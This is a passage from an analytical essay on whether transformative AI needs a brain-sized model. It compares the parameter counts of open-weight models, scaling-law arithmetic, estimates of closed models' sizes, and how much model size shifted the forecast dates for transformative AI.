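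K3.1 Pro matches the best closed models on some tests but not on others. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, 问舟 gives it 65.7%, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On Agent Arena, which scores models on long tasks for real users, K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models but 13th overall.

The table compares K3 with three other open-weight models. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* lists K3's training data among the details that Moonshot AI withheld at launch. The compute column gives six times active parameters times training tokens, which leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning.

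| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Compute (FLOP) | How many times smaller than 3×10^14 (total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 480 | 3.0×10^24 | 300 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2,500 | 2.5×10^24 | 1,060 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 670 | 9.7×10^24 | 190 |
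| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Undisclosed at launch | Unknown | Unknown | 107 |

All three known ratios are far above 20 tokens per active parameter. Sparse models have a higher optimal ratio than dense ones, but the three ratios also exceed the 350 in the informal estimate of a sparse brain-size model. V4-Pro has 21 tokens per total parameter, but the closeness to 20 is probably a coincidence, since V4-Flash has 113.

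For V4-Pro's training compute, the 20:1 rule gives a dense model with 280 billion parameters and 5.7 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used nearly six times as many tokens and about a sixth as many active parameters. A forecaster can therefore use the rule to find the dense model that needs the least training compute for a given performance, but not to predict what developers will build.

### Estimates for closed models

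OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models, but there is some information about training compute. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 operations for GPT-6 Astra. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of the models.

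A dense model with 3×10^14 parameters trained with 10^27 FLOP could process only about 560 billion tokens, or one for every 540 parameters, so GPT-6 Astra is almost certainly not such a model. A sparse model of that total size, with the same share of active parameters as K3, could process 15 trillion tokens. Such a model is possible, but it would need about 100 times as much computation per token as K3, which would make it very expensive to run. The 20:1 rule gives an optimal dense model size of 2.9 trillion parameters for 10^27 FLOP and 0.9 trillion for 10^26.

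Outsiders have also tried to estimate the sizes of closed models from evidence such as price and speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* used this method to estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, has about 400 billion parameters. A larger model takes longer to produce each token and costs more to run, so a fast, cheap model is probably small. But price and speed also depend on the developer's profit margin and how efficiently it runs the model.

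Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, estimated model sizes from factual recall instead. Li assembled 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity, mostly from public databases and an AI model, then fitted a line relating the scores of 89 open-weight models to their sizes and extended it to closed models. This gave an estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* found that Li's code raised negative scores to zero, which inflated small models' scores, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion.

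Li agreed that the method can't yet estimate closed models' sizes reliably. In Li's recalculations, different scoring rules and comparison models gave between 6.4 trillion and 40.8 trillion parameters for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and using only one source of questions raised the estimate to about 163 trillion. Even that is only about half of 3×10^14. These models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, so the estimates don't rule out larger successors.

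### Adding the cost of running the model

The compute-optimal rule minimizes training compute alone, but a model also performs about 2N operations for every token it processes in use. If it processes T tokens over its working life, training and use together take:

C_total = 6ND + 2NT

In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2023), Nikhil Sardana and colleagues proposed choosing N and D to minimize this total for a given loss. With the loss formula used for compute-optimal training, the condition for the best choice is:

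αA/N^α = (1 + T/(3D)) × βB/D^β

When T is zero, this is the ordinary compute-optimal condition. As T grows, reducing N saves more compute, because each later use of a smaller model takes less compute. The best model is then smaller and is trained on more text to make up for its size.

The next table applies the 2024 refit to a dense model. In every row, the model reaches the same loss, the lowest that 10^26 FLOP of training can achieve. A quadrillion tokens (10^15) would be a million tokens for each of a billion users.

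| Tokens processed in use | Best size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Total compute (FLOP) | Total if the developer ignores use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0×10^12 | 1.6×10^13 | 16 | 1.0×10^26 | 1.0×10^26 |
| 10^14 | 5.0×10^11 | 4.2×10^13 | 83 | 2.3×10^26 | 3.0×10^26 |
| 10^15 | 3.1×10^11 | 1.4×10^14 | 470 | 8.7×10^26 | 2.1×10^27 |
| 10^16 | 2.2×10^11 | 6.2×10^14 | 2,800 | 5.3×10^27 | 2.0×10^28 |

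If a model will process a quadrillion tokens, its developer can cut total compute by almost 60% by using 2.6 times as much compute in training to get a model less than a third of the size. The best ratio is 470 training tokens per parameter, close to K2's 480 per active parameter, though K2 is sparse and Moonshot AI may have had other reasons for its choice. The model in the last row would need about twice as much text as Epoch AI's central estimate of the usable public supply. A model with fewer than about 150 billion parameters could not reach this loss with any amount of text.

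These calculations rely on the loss formula at ratios far above 20, where most scaling studies have few models. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, tested such ratios with 104 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three web datasets. They rewrote the formula in terms of compute and M, the number of tokens per parameter, assuming that α and β are equal:

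L = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η)) × C^(−η)

Here η is half of α, and a and b are fitted constants. A higher M changes the expression in brackets but not the exponent on compute. Models trained far past the optimum therefore have a higher loss for the same compute, but they improve at the same rate as compute grows. The experiments showed this pattern for ratios from 20 to 640. From small runs, Gadre and colleagues accurately predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, which took 300 times as much compute as all the runs used for the fit.

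They could also predict average error on 17 tests from the loss, but found error on individual tests harder to predict. Their results support training at ratios like those of K2 and V4-Pro, although their models were much smaller and all dense. V4-Flash's ratio is about four times the highest they tried.

The pressure to keep models small will probably continue. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. A brain-size model would also need far more memory than K3.1 Pro, which by 问舟's figures takes up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter. At the same precision, a model with 3×10^14 parameters would take up 150 terabytes, more than ten times the memory of a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips.

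### Ability from reasoning and further training

Developers can also improve a model's answers by having it reason for longer before answering. *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese financial certification exams, ran models at several levels of reasoning effort. More effort raised both the score and the cost for every model with an adjustable effort setting. Further training helps too. K3.1 Pro is the same size as K3 but scored 3.5 points higher.

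Among nine open-weight models, scores on that test still rose with total parameters (a correlation of 0.82), and most models' errors came mainly from gaps in knowledge. But a DeepSeek model beat three models with about twice as many parameters, around a trillion each.

Parameter count seems to matter most for recalling facts. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* confirmed Li's finding that open-weight models of a given size got no better at recalling obscure facts between 2023 and April 2026. Over the same period, such models improved, often dramatically, on tests of general knowledge and programming. If transformative work depends more on reasoning than on recall, better training can replace a large share of the parameters, though a smaller model may have to look up more facts.

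Moonshot AI's K3 has 2.8 times as many parameters as K2. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the company argued that open-weight developers had focused mostly on reasoning and reinforcement learning while staying near a trillion parameters, and would fall further behind closed models unless they also scaled up the initial training. The company also claims about 2.5 times better scaling efficiency for K3. Because both size and efficiency changed, K3's improvement doesn't show how much the extra parameters helped.

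### Does this ability count against a brain-size requirement?

In 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, with a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) describes how an OpenAI system refuted a central conjecture of computer science, that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

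One reading is that a model doesn't need 3×10^14 parameters to do work of transformative quality. The best human mathematicians had failed to solve these problems, and the models that solved them were almost certainly far smaller than that. The Navier–Stokes result also shows how developers can use more computation without adding parameters. The agents worked for 88 hours, which adds up to about 100 years of continuous work by one agent.

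A hundredfold difference in size overstates the evidence, however, because Cotra's figure was for 2020 algorithms. Astral Codex Ten puts algorithmic progress at about threefold a year. Over six years, that cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 730, which under the 20:1 rule means a model about 27 times smaller. A 2026 model with 11 trillion parameters would then match a 2020-style model with 3×10^14. K3 has about a quarter of those 11 trillion parameters in total, but its active parameters number less than a hundredth of them. Cotra's range also went down to 10^13 parameters, 3.6 times K3's total.

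Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a proof checker can verify every attempt. Chess programs beat the best players long before any network approached the size of a brain, and that showed little about other work. The models of 2026 are much more general than a chess program, since they also write software and answer financial exam questions, so their success is stronger evidence than a chess victory. But it doesn't test whether a model of this size can learn an unfamiliar job as people do.

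The other reading starts from the definition of transformative AI as AI with a certain effect on the world. According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*, OpenAI and Anthropic together earn revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year, and the generative AI market is about one-thousandth the size of the world economy. By that measure, AI has not yet had an effect like the Industrial Revolution's.

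Revenue is a late and incomplete measure, though. Epoch AI expects it to keep rising for a while even if models stop improving, because businesses take time to adopt existing models. If the whole market tripled every year, it would reach a tenth of today's world economy in a little over four years. Cotra's method estimates when someone could train a sufficient model, so low revenue in 2026 doesn't show that current models are too small.

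The mathematical results make a brain-size requirement less likely, especially for transformation in which AI does the work of scientists. They are weaker evidence about transformation in which AI does most ordinary jobs. If models of this size took over most research and office work, the case for needing 3×10^14 parameters would fail. The case would be stronger than it is now if these models kept failing at jobs that need continual learning, despite better training, while larger models succeeded.

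The same models are also a test of the Direct Approach. Under the refit, the best dense model for 10^27 FLOP has a loss 0.042 above E, over nine times the central target of 0.0044. Four years of algorithmic progress since 2022, at threefold a year, narrows the gap to 0.019, still more than four times the target. If these figures are roughly right, models can solve famous problems long before they can imitate human writing over the length of several papers. That supports Barnett and Besiroglu's decision to call their estimate an upper bound, and suggests that the loss target, like brain size, may greatly overstate the model size required.

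### How much did model size affect the forecast date?

In the February 2026 review for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared Cotra's inputs with what happened. Effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. On a log scale, faster algorithmic progress accounted for about three quarters of the gap. The rest came from physical compute, partly because the forecasts left out the trend towards longer training runs.

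GPT-6 Astra's training took about 3,200 times as much compute as GPT-3's. That is growth of about 3.8-fold a year over six years, which fits the measured trend of 3.6-fold a year that Alexander cites for physical compute.

Alexander thinks the choice of anchor hardly mattered. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and the one he finds most plausible, a brain-size model with a horizon of hours to days, lies near the average, so using it alone barely changes the forecast. He rules out the shortest horizon because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, according to measurements by the research organisation METR. But the length of a task isn't the same as the effective horizon in training. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next token can succeed at long tasks, which could instead suggest that a short training horizon is enough.

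Suppose transformative AI required 12 orders of magnitude more compute than was available in 2020, the distance Alexander mentions. Developers would reach that level in about 22 years if compute grew 3.6-fold a year, and in about 12 years if it grew 10.7-fold. To bring the date forward by the same ten years while keeping growth at 3.6-fold, a forecaster would have to reduce the compute requirement by 5.5 orders of magnitude. Under the 20:1 rule, that means a model about 570 times smaller, with roughly 500 billion parameters. Under Cotra's own data rule, it means a model about 1,200 times smaller.

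An error of that size is possible, since Cotra's range for the parameter count spans a factor of 10,000. But at the growth rates that occurred, a hundredfold error in the parameter count changes the forecast date by only about four years under the 20:1 rule. Model size therefore mattered less than the rate of progress, though it could still determine whether a forecast falls before or after 2030.

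Critics had noticed some of these weaknesses earlier. nostalgebraist pointed out that Cotra had spent little time on algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the forecast was overconfident because it used single values for important rates instead of ranges. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median.

Alexander says the corrected date of 2030 from Davidson's model matches current opinion. That agreement doesn't confirm the brain-size assumption, because current opinions are also forecasts, and a much smaller AI model would change the date by only a few years.

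The arrival date of transformative AI could provide a better test. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for six years, GPT-6 Astra's 10^27 FLOP is equivalent to about 7×10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. A dense brain-size model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would need 15 times as much. If this 2020-equivalent compute grows 10.7-fold a year, developers would reach that level in early 2028, Cotra's medium-horizon median in 2031 and her long-horizon median in late 2034. Transformative AI well before 2028 would be evidence that a brain-size model was not necessary, while a later arrival could mean either a longer horizon or slower progress.
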